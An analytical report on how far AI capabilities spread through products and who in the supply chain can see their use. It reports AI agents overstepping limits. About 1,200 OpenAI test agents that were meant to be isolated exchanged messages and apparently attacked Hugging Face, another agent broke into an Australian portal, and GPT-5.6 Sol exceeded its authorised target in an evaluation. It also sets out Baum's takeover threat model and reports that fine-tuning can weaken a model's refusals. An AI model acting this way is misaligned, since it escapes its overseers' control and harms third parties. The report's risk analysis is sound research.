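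*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, so the percentage of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at one.

After the question's wording changed to "Super Intelligence", the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established whether the new name caused this. The earlier "do not know" figure is more relevant to supply chains, because it shows that almost one business in ten could not say whether it had used AI in the previous two weeks even when the question used the familiar term. Some respondents may not have known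 what their colleagues were doing, but software companies that add AI features for existing customers would produce the same uncertainty. Some of the businesses that answered "no" may also have been using AI without realising it.

Other surveys find much higher rates of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of firms actively used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work.

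Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* describes the dispute over such gaps, which began before the Census Bureau broadened its question. Critics thought the original wording was too restrictive, and that employees asked about their own work might report more use than managers asked about the whole business. Defenders replied that only the government can reach a representative sample of businesses, including those outside technology. The Census data are better for judging how far AI has spread among ordinary small businesses, while surveys of workers can pick up use that managers don't know about.

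The Census figures are too broad in one way and too narrow in others to trace one model's uses. Before October 2026, the survey question listed machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a business could answer yes because it used a forecasting program with no foundation model. The survey leaves out households, self-employed people without staff, and all other countries. It also counts a business with one chatbot the same as one with 500 agents, and the percentage would be the same whether all the businesses relied on one model or on 300 different ones.

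## Why a product can do more than the model that was tested

A foundation model's weights do nothing until someone runs them in a harness, so every test result describes a particular configuration of model and harness. Product makers rarely use the same configuration as the tester, which means that test results for the foundation model don't establish what their products can do. Counts of configurations and users don't establish this either.

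The capabilities in circulation are everything that the configurations now available to somebody can do. If K is the set of those configurations, and cap(k) is the set of tasks that configuration k can complete, then

capabilities in circulation = the union of cap(k) for every k in K.

A union of tasks counts each task once, so ten thousand chatbots that answer the same question about late parcels add only one task. A single unusual configuration, however, may add a task that nothing else can do.

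The definition should specify a success rate and a budget. Suppose an agent completes a task in 1% of attempts. That rate would be useless to a shop, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The definition should also specify who "somebody" is, because a developer's staff may have configurations that no customer can buy.

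A benchmark score is the first of three things that people often mistake for the capabilities in circulation. It is the result of one configuration on a fixed set of tasks, and it can overstate or understate those capabilities. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle games without instructions, but independent tests suggested narrower gains, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

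Developers' announcements are also a poor substitute, because a developer may announce a model months before customers can use it and has no reason to announce what others later build on it. Data on actual use, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, leave out what people could do with a product but haven't tried. These untried abilities matter for rare and serious harms, because one person may need to use one only once to cause such a harm.

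### Four ways to get more from a finished model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much people can improve a model after its initial training. They expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and p* with a new technique. If reaching p* without the technique would take training compute C′, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the benchmark score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

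| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers and pick one | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
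| An agent that plans, keeps a memory and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in their survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues worked only from other people's published results, often could give only a lower bound, and said they had little confidence in any single estimate. The last row also shows that a huge gain can be limited to a narrow range of tasks.

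These numbers are out of date. They describe models of roughly GPT-3's generation, and developers have since built some of the techniques into the models themselves. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as something users typed into the prompt and later became a built-in feature, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out. A product maker therefore can't get the same gain by adding it again. But the mechanisms remain, and so does the difference in cost that worried Davidson and colleagues, which is that a great many organisations can afford to improve a leading model that very few could afford to train.

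**Fine-tuning** can make a small model outperform a much larger one at a particular job. The tool-using model in the table's first row had 6.7 billion weights and beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on several benchmarks.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals of certain requests, just as it can undo trained-in fairness. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning two commercial chat models of the time on harmless examples made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful examples. A product maker could therefore weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident, and not notice if it tests only whether the model has become better at its job.

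**Tools** give a system information and actions that the model lacks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested coding agents on repairs to existing software. In early runs the agents could reach the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the real repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs because they wanted to measure programming skill, but a customer who only wants working software would count finding the repair as an ability of the product.

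**More computing time per answer** lets a model reason for longer or try more solutions. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle test, and 87.5% in a configuration that used 172 times the compute, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). The extra compute was expensive, so some abilities may be available only to people who can pay for it.

**Combining models** lets one make up for another's mistakes. In the table, one model produces answers and another picks the best. NVIDIA describes a week-long programming run in which a main agent did the work and a supervising program intervened when progress stalled. The harness can also take over work from the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes "production auto-everything" configurations, in which the harness performs every critical step and the model only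 fills in templates. Strong and weak models then get nearly the same scores. A cheap model in such a harness may be enough for a task that it would fail if it had to manage the steps itself.

### How restrictions and bad plumbing take abilities away

Many products can do much less than their models. The furniture shop's model could discuss the 1996 presidential election, but its system prompt restricts it to orders, and the harness caps payouts at €200. These restrictions are part of the configuration. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI ran that evaluation "without production safeguards", so the figure doesn't measure how often the product a customer buys would do the same.

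Product makers also lose some of a model's abilities by accident. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% on a benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. In another they cite, models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost up to 29 percentage points when researchers moved them to a different harness. In Liu and Han's own tests, the open-source harness OpenCode trailed two others by 8 to 9 points with one model, Qwen3.8-27B. The deficit was associated with answers that hit the output limit and that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue.

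If a product performs badly because of its adapter, a single software update can make it perform well overnight, without a new model.

### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In this test an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder gives the formula for each level's score as (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1, so an agent scores 1% if it takes 100 actions where a human takes 10.

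The two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and replaced earlier material with a summary when a conversation grew long ("compaction"). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results at six settings for how much the model reasons.

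| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

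The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are Astra's best results with the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, respectively, but it reached them at different reasoning efforts. At the same effort, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted. That run also cost less than the best Standard run.

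OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely reason in July. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output text. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra suggest the same.

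Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all API users, as long as testers report them and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses that people build for the benchmark. In ARC Prize's testing with Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness that contained its makers' understanding of one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports.

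The Astra result shows that two configurations of a model with the same weights can differ enormously. OpenAI advises API customers to use its newer interface, retain reasoning and turn on compaction, so a product maker still using the old interface may be selling a much weaker product than a competitor with the same model.

The 37-point difference comes from one experiment and should not be generalized to all products. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so the experiment mainly shows that a neutral test understated what OpenAI's own products could do. It is weaker evidence of how far an outside product maker could go beyond them. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what customers ask of a product. Forgetting severely hurts performance in a long game, but it matters less for the furniture shop's chatbot, which can settle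 most complaints in a few messages.

### Smaller differences in everyday work

The effect is much smaller in coding. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long system prompts, special tools for files and automatic compaction. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked.

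On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and repeating the run with the same harness also changed 13%. No harness was best with every model. Four of the models also attempted most of the other tasks, where Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. The exceptions depended on the pairing of harness and model. OpenCode, which did poorly with Qwen3.8-27B, beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, although 45 tasks is a small sample.

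*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is consistent with this. In its tests, differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Harnesses made more difference to token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. Halving the cost lets someone with a fixed budget make twice as many attempts, so a harness can make a task feasible without raising the success rate per attempt.

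Other studies found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores on software repairs ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for the older GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Claude range covers two versions of the model, so the harness's effect may be even smaller than the range suggests. A plausible explanation is that stronger models need less help from the harness. Some of the larger gaps may also be noise, because ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points in a study that Liu and Han cite.

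Outside coding, the harness's effect varies by task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.151 on a set of web-browsing tasks, though the second estimate is very uncertain. In investment-banking work, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that the same model's scores on GAIA, a test for general assistants, differed by up to 28 points across three harnesses.

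These findings can be reconciled with the Astra result by looking at what each harness left out. All three of Liu and Han's harnesses gave the model a command line and a usable record of its earlier steps, while the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 dropped most of the reasoning behind those steps. So swapping one competent harness for another usually changes little, but supplying something the model was missing can change a great deal. An assessor should worry less about which popular coding harness a product uses than about whether the product has a tool, memory or data that the tested configuration lacked.

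### Baum's argument about combined systems

The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities, and a system can have one that none of its parts has. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, makes this argument about the most extreme case, in which AI systems take control of the world with catastrophic results. He lists six abilities that such a takeover might require: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and economic productivity. A seventh characteristic is having goals that would lead to catastrophe. His simplified model is

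R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7).

R is the risk, P_T is the probability that the system could take over, given its six abilities, and P_K is the probability that, if it could, it would do so with catastrophic results.

Baum then considers systems that combine a language model with other kinds of AI. Language models might be good at manipulating people and at some economic work, while other programs might be better at strategy or at improving themselves. A system that joined them could have the whole set of abilities even if neither component did. An assessor who found a low P_T when testing each component alone would have learned little about P_T for the combination. In the earlier formula, joining two components adds a new configuration to K, and its set of tasks can include some in neither component's set.

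One of his examples is a system that Meta's researchers built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move their armies. They combined a language model with planning and learning algorithms. The system needs the language model to talk opponents into alliances, and it needs planning to avoid promising moves that would lose the game.

Baum's argument shows that a system containing a language model could possibly take over, but he does not describe a particular system that could do so, and he leaves open whether the language model would be the main component or a minor one. Whether a system could take over depends on whether its components' abilities work together in practice. If one component plans well and another writes persuasively, combining them doesn't help unless the harness can pass the plan between them in a usable form. Integration failures in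 coding agents show how easily this can go wrong.

In 2024, Baum judged that language models fell well short of what takeover would need, with planning a major weakness. GPT-4 struggled even to write sentences that still made sense with the words reversed. Two years later Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and its notes contained multi-step plans. Baum's suggestion that the strategy might have to come from another component therefore looks dated, at least for closed games. His definition of strategy is harder to meet, because it includes planning against intelligent opponents in a complex world. His argument about combinations doesn't depend on which component supplies which ability.

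### Do developers already test with strong harnesses?

Developers have a good reply to much of this. They know their models best, and they build strong harnesses because they have a strong incentive to get high scores. OpenAI itself complained that ARC Prize's harness was too weak. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that vendors' own coding scores are consistently higher than the best open-source results, by 2 to 4 points for recent Claude and Gemini models. If the developer's configuration is already close to the best available, outsiders can add little, and a test before release gives a fair idea of what products will do.

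For general coding, outside product makers are unlikely to discover a major hidden ability in a model by repeatedly rewriting their prompts. Liu and Han's results support this. One study they cite followed 35 successive releases of a harness and found no significant gain in a fixed model's score, although the releases nearly doubled the model's token use.

The reply is weaker when the product maker adds something the developer didn't have. A developer can't test with a hospital's private records, a laboratory's equipment or a competitor's unreleased model. It also can't test before release with tools that others build afterwards. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 reached this score in an open-source harness, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's verified score as 30.16%. The higher score is a vendor's claim, and the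 comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games, some of which anyone can practise on in advance. Even so, anyone can now use the model with that harness, whether or not Anthropic tested a similar setup in July.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. Measurements since then make it hard to decide how large the buffer should be. A buffer of two points would have covered the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent in Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, but one of 40 points would not have covered the gap between Astra's two scores at high effort. A single buffer would therefore be too large for some kinds of task and too small for others.

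The buffer should also depend on how the developer releases the model. The developer cannot filter or withdraw an open-weight model, so its buffer has to cover whatever anyone may add to the model for as long as copies exist.

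## What each party in the chain can see

A developer would have to know which tools, data and permissions other companies have added to its model to set a sensible buffer. It can find some of this information in the requests that reach its servers. Hosts, product makers and their customers hold much of the rest, and nobody has recorded what is left.

The table describes a typical case with six separate parties. A company that fills several roles sees more. OpenAI, for example, is the developer, host and product maker for ChatGPT.

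| Party | What it observes | What it cannot observe | Why not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model; requests to its own API and apps | Requests through other hosts; private copies of open weights; what a product does with an answer | Other companies hold those records, and a downloaded copy sends nothing back |
| Host | Which accounts use which models, and how much; the text that passes through its machines | How the developer trained the model; what happens after the answer leaves | The developer keeps training details secret, and the product runs elsewhere |
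| Product maker | Its own prompts, tools, permissions and logs; its customers' complaints | The model's training data and unpublished faults; changes made upstream without notice | Suppliers protect trade secrets and do not announce every change |
| Business customer | Its own settings; how its staff use the product; the results | Often, which model the product uses and what the system prompt says; failures at other customers | The seller keeps its design secret and can replace the model in an update |
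| User | Their own conversation and what came of it | Which companies handled it; whether other people had the same problem | The product shows only the finished answer |
| Regulator | What companies publish or hand over; complaints and reported incidents | Everyday use; unreported incidents; models that a laboratory keeps to itself | It has no routine access to logs, and must know whom to ask and for what |

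*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds another party, the "recipient", who experiences what an AI system does but had no part in it. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software is a recipient. She may be the only person who knows that the software got her employment history wrong, but she may not know that the employer used AI.

The host's machines have to process the whole prompt, whoever wrote its parts, because a model can respond only to text that it receives. In the furniture shop's case, that included the refund limit and the customer's order record. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on how system prompts can bias a model, argues that each organisation in a chain can see only the prompts that it contributes. This is true of a product maker, which cannot read instructions that its supplier adds, and of the product maker's customers,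 but not of the host. Whether anyone at the host may read or keep the full prompt depends on the contract.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, call the limit of a party's view the "accountability horizon". It often lies just beyond the firms a company buys from and sells to. *Position is Power* stresses that the horizon has structural causes as well as technical ones. Better logging software would not remove it, because each party is a separate business that decides what to tell the others. The concept comes from an analysis of how supply chains work rather than from measurements, so an assessor cannot use it to determine how many steps a typical company can see.

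### Why the records stop where they do

In some business contracts, the developer or host promises not to keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers. A hospital may insist on this to protect its patients. An automatic filter can still check the text as it passes through, but if the developer later learns of a new kind of misuse, it has no stored requests to search for earlier cases.

Trade secrecy limits what information passes in both directions. A developer may keep the details of its model from product makers, and a product maker may keep its system prompt from everyone. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked 14 developers for information on 100 points and recorded several reasons for withholding it. Some developers feared lawsuits over their training data, and some wanted to protect details of their models from competitors.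 Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing information, which was enough to stop some of it from coming out. In other cases the developer did not have the information, either because producing it would have been expensive or because another company held it.

When a host resells a model, the host often holds the usage records instead of the developer, as with the requests missing from Anthropic's API data. The host may then have to enforce the developer's rules. Amazon told Bommasani and colleagues that its Bedrock service automatically looks for signs of abuse, may ask customers how they are using a model, and may suspend those who will not comply with Amazon's terms or the model developer's. If product makers reach a model through a routing service, the developer might see one very large customer instead of thousands of product makers.

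When someone runs open weights privately, the developer has at most a record of the download. The person running them may keep excellent logs, but nobody else knows the logs exist.

Unannounced changes can make a party's knowledge out of date. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 13 developers it covered published a log of changes to their models. Six of them, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire versions, which can make it hard for a product maker to know which version it is using. Product makers may also change a prompt or a model without notice, so a customer who tested the product in March may be using a different configuration in April.

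Developers keep some models in-house for months before release, and never release others. While a model is in-house, no outside host, product maker or customer can notice its faults. Outsiders know only what the developer tells them, unless the model does something that affects them directly.

People inside these companies also tend to leave questions about harm to somebody else. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. They asked about questions that engineers are meant to consider under responsible AI guidelines, such as how a system might cause harm. The engineers often thought these questions were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on the answers. Engineers build software from modules that others can reuse for many purposes, so someone working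 on one module can easily regard its eventual use as the responsibility of whoever builds on it, and any fault in its components as the responsibility of whoever supplied them.

Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, and companies may have changed since 2023. But the interviews suggest that more data would not be enough, because an engineer who thinks downstream use is someone else's job has little reason to study usage logs, even with full access to them.

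### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times, provides the most systematic evidence on what developers tell the public. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens downstream. One indicator, for example, is whether a developer discloses how its model's use breaks down by country. Two researchers score each company separately and then settle their differences, and the company can contest the result.

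The "Impact" group of downstream indicators covers who uses a model and in which products. "Usage data", which became a separate group in 2025, covers how much people use it and for what.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average total score | All downstream indicators | Impact | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | About 45% | 11% | No separate group |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 65% | 15% | No separate group |
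| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 49% | 29% | 25% |

The downstream averages overstate how much developers know, or at least disclose, about actual use. In 2025 every company stated which uses it permits and forbids, and companies get many of their downstream points for such policies. Far fewer disclosed how people were using their models.

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) found that only three developers gave even a minimal idea of how many applications other people had built on their models. None disclosed which market sectors, individuals or regions its model affected, and none published any kind of usage report. In 2024, all 14 developers again scored zero on these four points. In that year's edition, Bommasani and colleagues attributed this to developers generally not knowing how people use their models unless a company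 further down the chain monitors use and shares what it learns.

Two years after the first edition, Wan and colleagues still found no company that published detailed usage statistics for its main model, though nine of the 13 named the five main channels through which they distribute it. An assessor can therefore often find out where a model is sold, but not how much each channel sells.

The impact score rose from 15% to 29%, but the questions had changed, so the rise does not show that companies became more open. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The old impact indicators covered affected sectors and people, while the new ones cover facts such as the five largest products that use the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's web page, also acknowledges that the researchers made several indicators harder to meet, which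 makes the fall in the total score harder to interpret. Participation clearly fell, as 14 of the 19 developers that the researchers contacted in 2024 prepared reports on themselves, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. Microsoft was among those that declined.

Since 2025, a developer has been able to earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, had the two highest scores for usage data, at 80% and 100% respectively. But both told the researchers that they lacked information from the companies deploying their models about how heavily those companies use them and for what. Even a developer willing to answer almost every question may therefore be unable to say how its models are used.

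Other developers probably know more than they publish. Companies that supply their models through an API can monitor requests, which developers of open-weight models mostly cannot do, yet the two groups had the same median score on the index's downstream indicators in 2024. The index counts only public disclosure, not what developers tell regulators or customers privately. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they share much more with their customers than with the public.

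The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). That edition's scores cover models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and companies may have published more about their newer models.

### The argument that nobody has the full picture

Reed and colleagues, legal scholars in London, conclude that no single party has a complete picture of how an AI system works. The developer knows its model's limitations but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model for a particular job is often smaller and less technically skilled, although harm usually occurs in the setting where the adapted model is used. The user understands the job best but may not know about faults already found upstream.

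They use this conclusion to argue against putting all legal responsibility on one party. Microsoft, which would benefit from sharing responsibility with its customers in some cases and lose in others, funded the research. Their claim is about the chain behind one system. Applied to the total risk from all products, it becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Each party sees only what it runs.
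2. The parties do not pool what they see.
3. The total risk depends on the whole supply chain.
4. Therefore no party has enough information to work out the total risk.

"Enough" can be made exact. Let s be the complete state of the supply chain, meaning every configuration, everyone who uses it and everything that results. Let R(s) be the total risk, and let oᵢ(s) be the records that party i holds. Party i cannot work out the total risk if there are two possible states, s and s′, for which

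oᵢ(s) = oᵢ(s′) but R(s) ≠ R(s′).

Suppose a developer's logs contain 1,000 requests from a product that uses the model to write payment instructions. The product maker might be running trials with imaginary money, or its software might be sending the payments. The logs would be the same in both cases, though the second is riskier. The product maker's records would show which was happening, but they contain nothing about the other products built on the same model. If the parties pooled their records, they could distinguish many situations that none of them could distinguish alone.

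#### Does each party see only what it runs?

Some parties see more than the first premise suggests. A host sees instructions its customers wrote, and a developer with its own API can learn a good deal about the products that call it, including their tool descriptions and often the results those tools return.

A company may not know what its own AI systems are doing. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out while taking part in a test of hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

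The second delay was longer. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal in June and that OpenAI learned of it in August.

OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents itself, so no supplier's trade secrets or customer's contract kept it from seeing the evidence. It still needed a week to find that evidence in one case and more than a month in the other. Even a company with access to the records has to search them, and it may not know what to search for until a victim complains.

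Both cases involved the laboratory's own agents, so they are weak evidence of how quickly anyone would discover harm from a customer's product. A developer can see less of its customers' products than of its own experiments, which would tend to lengthen the delay. But a commercial product has an owner and paying users who may notice a fault within minutes, and few products run hundreds of agents on hacking tasks. The two cases are also known only because the intrusions came to light, so they cannot show how often OpenAI finds such problems promptly.

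#### Do the parties pool what they see?

The parties share a little of what they see. Developers publish some test results, customers report faults to their suppliers, and Anthropic publishes summaries of how people use Claude. The low scores for impact and usage data suggest that little of this reaches the public in a form that an assessor could add up.

Outsiders can try to pool this information themselves. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and searched Google for documents about them, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract from the news articles, press releases and company blogs they found who supplied, financed, owned or competed with whom. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and a network of about 9,700 organisations.

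The map is useful for finding companies on which many others depend, and it links each recorded relationship to its source document. It also shows the limits of public information. When Cen and colleagues removed organisations that appear in fewer than three entries, 4,520 remained, so more than half of the organisations have only one or two entries. Private deals are missing. Coverage is best around the large providers, where the search began, and is likely to be thinnest among small product makers. The map records relationships between organisations, but not how their systems are configured. For example, it could show that a bank buys from OpenAI, but not whether the bank's software only drafts letters or can also move money.

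Better searching would recover some facts that companies have published. For the six companies that did not submit a report in 2025, Wan and colleagues compared their own search with an AI agent's. The agent found additional downstream information on 3 to 14 indicators per company, mostly because it was good at locating facts scattered over many pages. It also collected irrelevant material that experts had to remove. But companies have never published most information about use, so no search can recover it.

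#### Does the risk depend on the whole?

Reed and colleagues give three reasons a company using an AI system may not know of a risk. Someone in the chain may know of the risk but not disclose it, usually to protect commercial confidentiality. The party that created the risk may be unaware of it. Or the risk may arise only when technologies from several suppliers work together, so nobody could have noticed it before the system was in use.

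A model may write database commands competently, and a database tool may carry out commands as intended, yet together they may delete a customer's records because the tool does not require confirmation. Neither supplier can see this problem in its own records until someone has combined the two.

Other risks depend much less on the whole chain. If a model tends to state the wrong dose for a particular medicine, its developer can discover this without knowing anything about the products that use the model. To estimate the total harm, the developer would need to know only roughly how many people ask about the medicine. An assessor may therefore not need to see every part of the chain to make a useful estimate, even though the total risk depends on every part. The strongest objections to the argument start from this distinction.

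### Do a few companies see most of the traffic?

A few companies train the leading models, and three dominate cloud computing. If most requests pass through the computers of half a dozen companies, those companies together could see most of what people do with AI, and an assessor would need their cooperation rather than that of thousands of organisations.

This is probably right about requests to the leading models, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The big cloud providers' market share covers all computing, including websites and company databases that have nothing to do with AI. To calculate the share of AI requests that a few companies handle, an assessor would need each company's total and an estimate for everyone else, but developers do not publish detailed figures even for their main models.

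Hosts that see most of the traffic may also miss most of the harm. In a hypothetical example, the big hosts see 80% of all requests, and one in a million of those causes serious harm. Among the 20% they do not see, the rate is ten in a million, perhaps because people who want to avoid monitoring choose private copies of open-weight models. Out of 100 million requests, the visible ones would cause 80 serious harms and the hidden ones 200, so the hosts would see less than a third of the harm. If the rates were reversed, they would see nearly all of it. An assessor cannot tell from traffic figures alone which case is closer to the truth.

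Hosts also see requests but not their consequences. A host can record that a model sent a product's software a request to cancel an order, but it cannot tell whether the cancellation was a mistake or whether an employee later corrected it. The product maker or its customer would know. The logs of a few large companies could therefore replace a survey of how people use AI much more easily than a survey of the harm it does.

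### Sampling, and Anthropic's Clio

An assessor may not have to examine every conversation, just as pollsters do not interview every voter. The main obstacle to sampling used to be privacy, since someone would have to read many other people's conversations.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's attempt to get around this in *Clio*. Clio is a system that uses a language model to summarise conversations in bulk, in these steps:

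1. The model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. The software groups conversations with similar attributes.
3. The model writes a title and a short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
4. The software discards groups that are too small, since a description of a few people's conversations could identify them.
5. It arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, which Anthropic's staff can browse.

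The staff see each group's description and size but don't read the individual conversations; a model does that. To check the method, the researchers made up nearly 20,000 conversations on known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They then applied it to a million conversations with Claude, all from the consumer product. Wan and colleagues credit this work, and later studies of economic tasks, with making Anthropic a leader in openness about usage.

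Clio can also reveal patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. Each request looked harmless, so a filter that judged one conversation at a time was unlikely to flag it. A human reviewer looking at a few examples might have missed the pattern too.

Clio is good evidence that a developer can learn what people commonly do with its products without its staff reading their conversations. It is less suited to detecting rare harms, because it removes small groups to protect privacy and may thereby remove a handful of people who are attempting something dangerous. Even if a perfect method found no case of some harm in a random million conversations, an assessor could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in a million. Among a billion conversations, that would allow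 up to about 3,000 cases.

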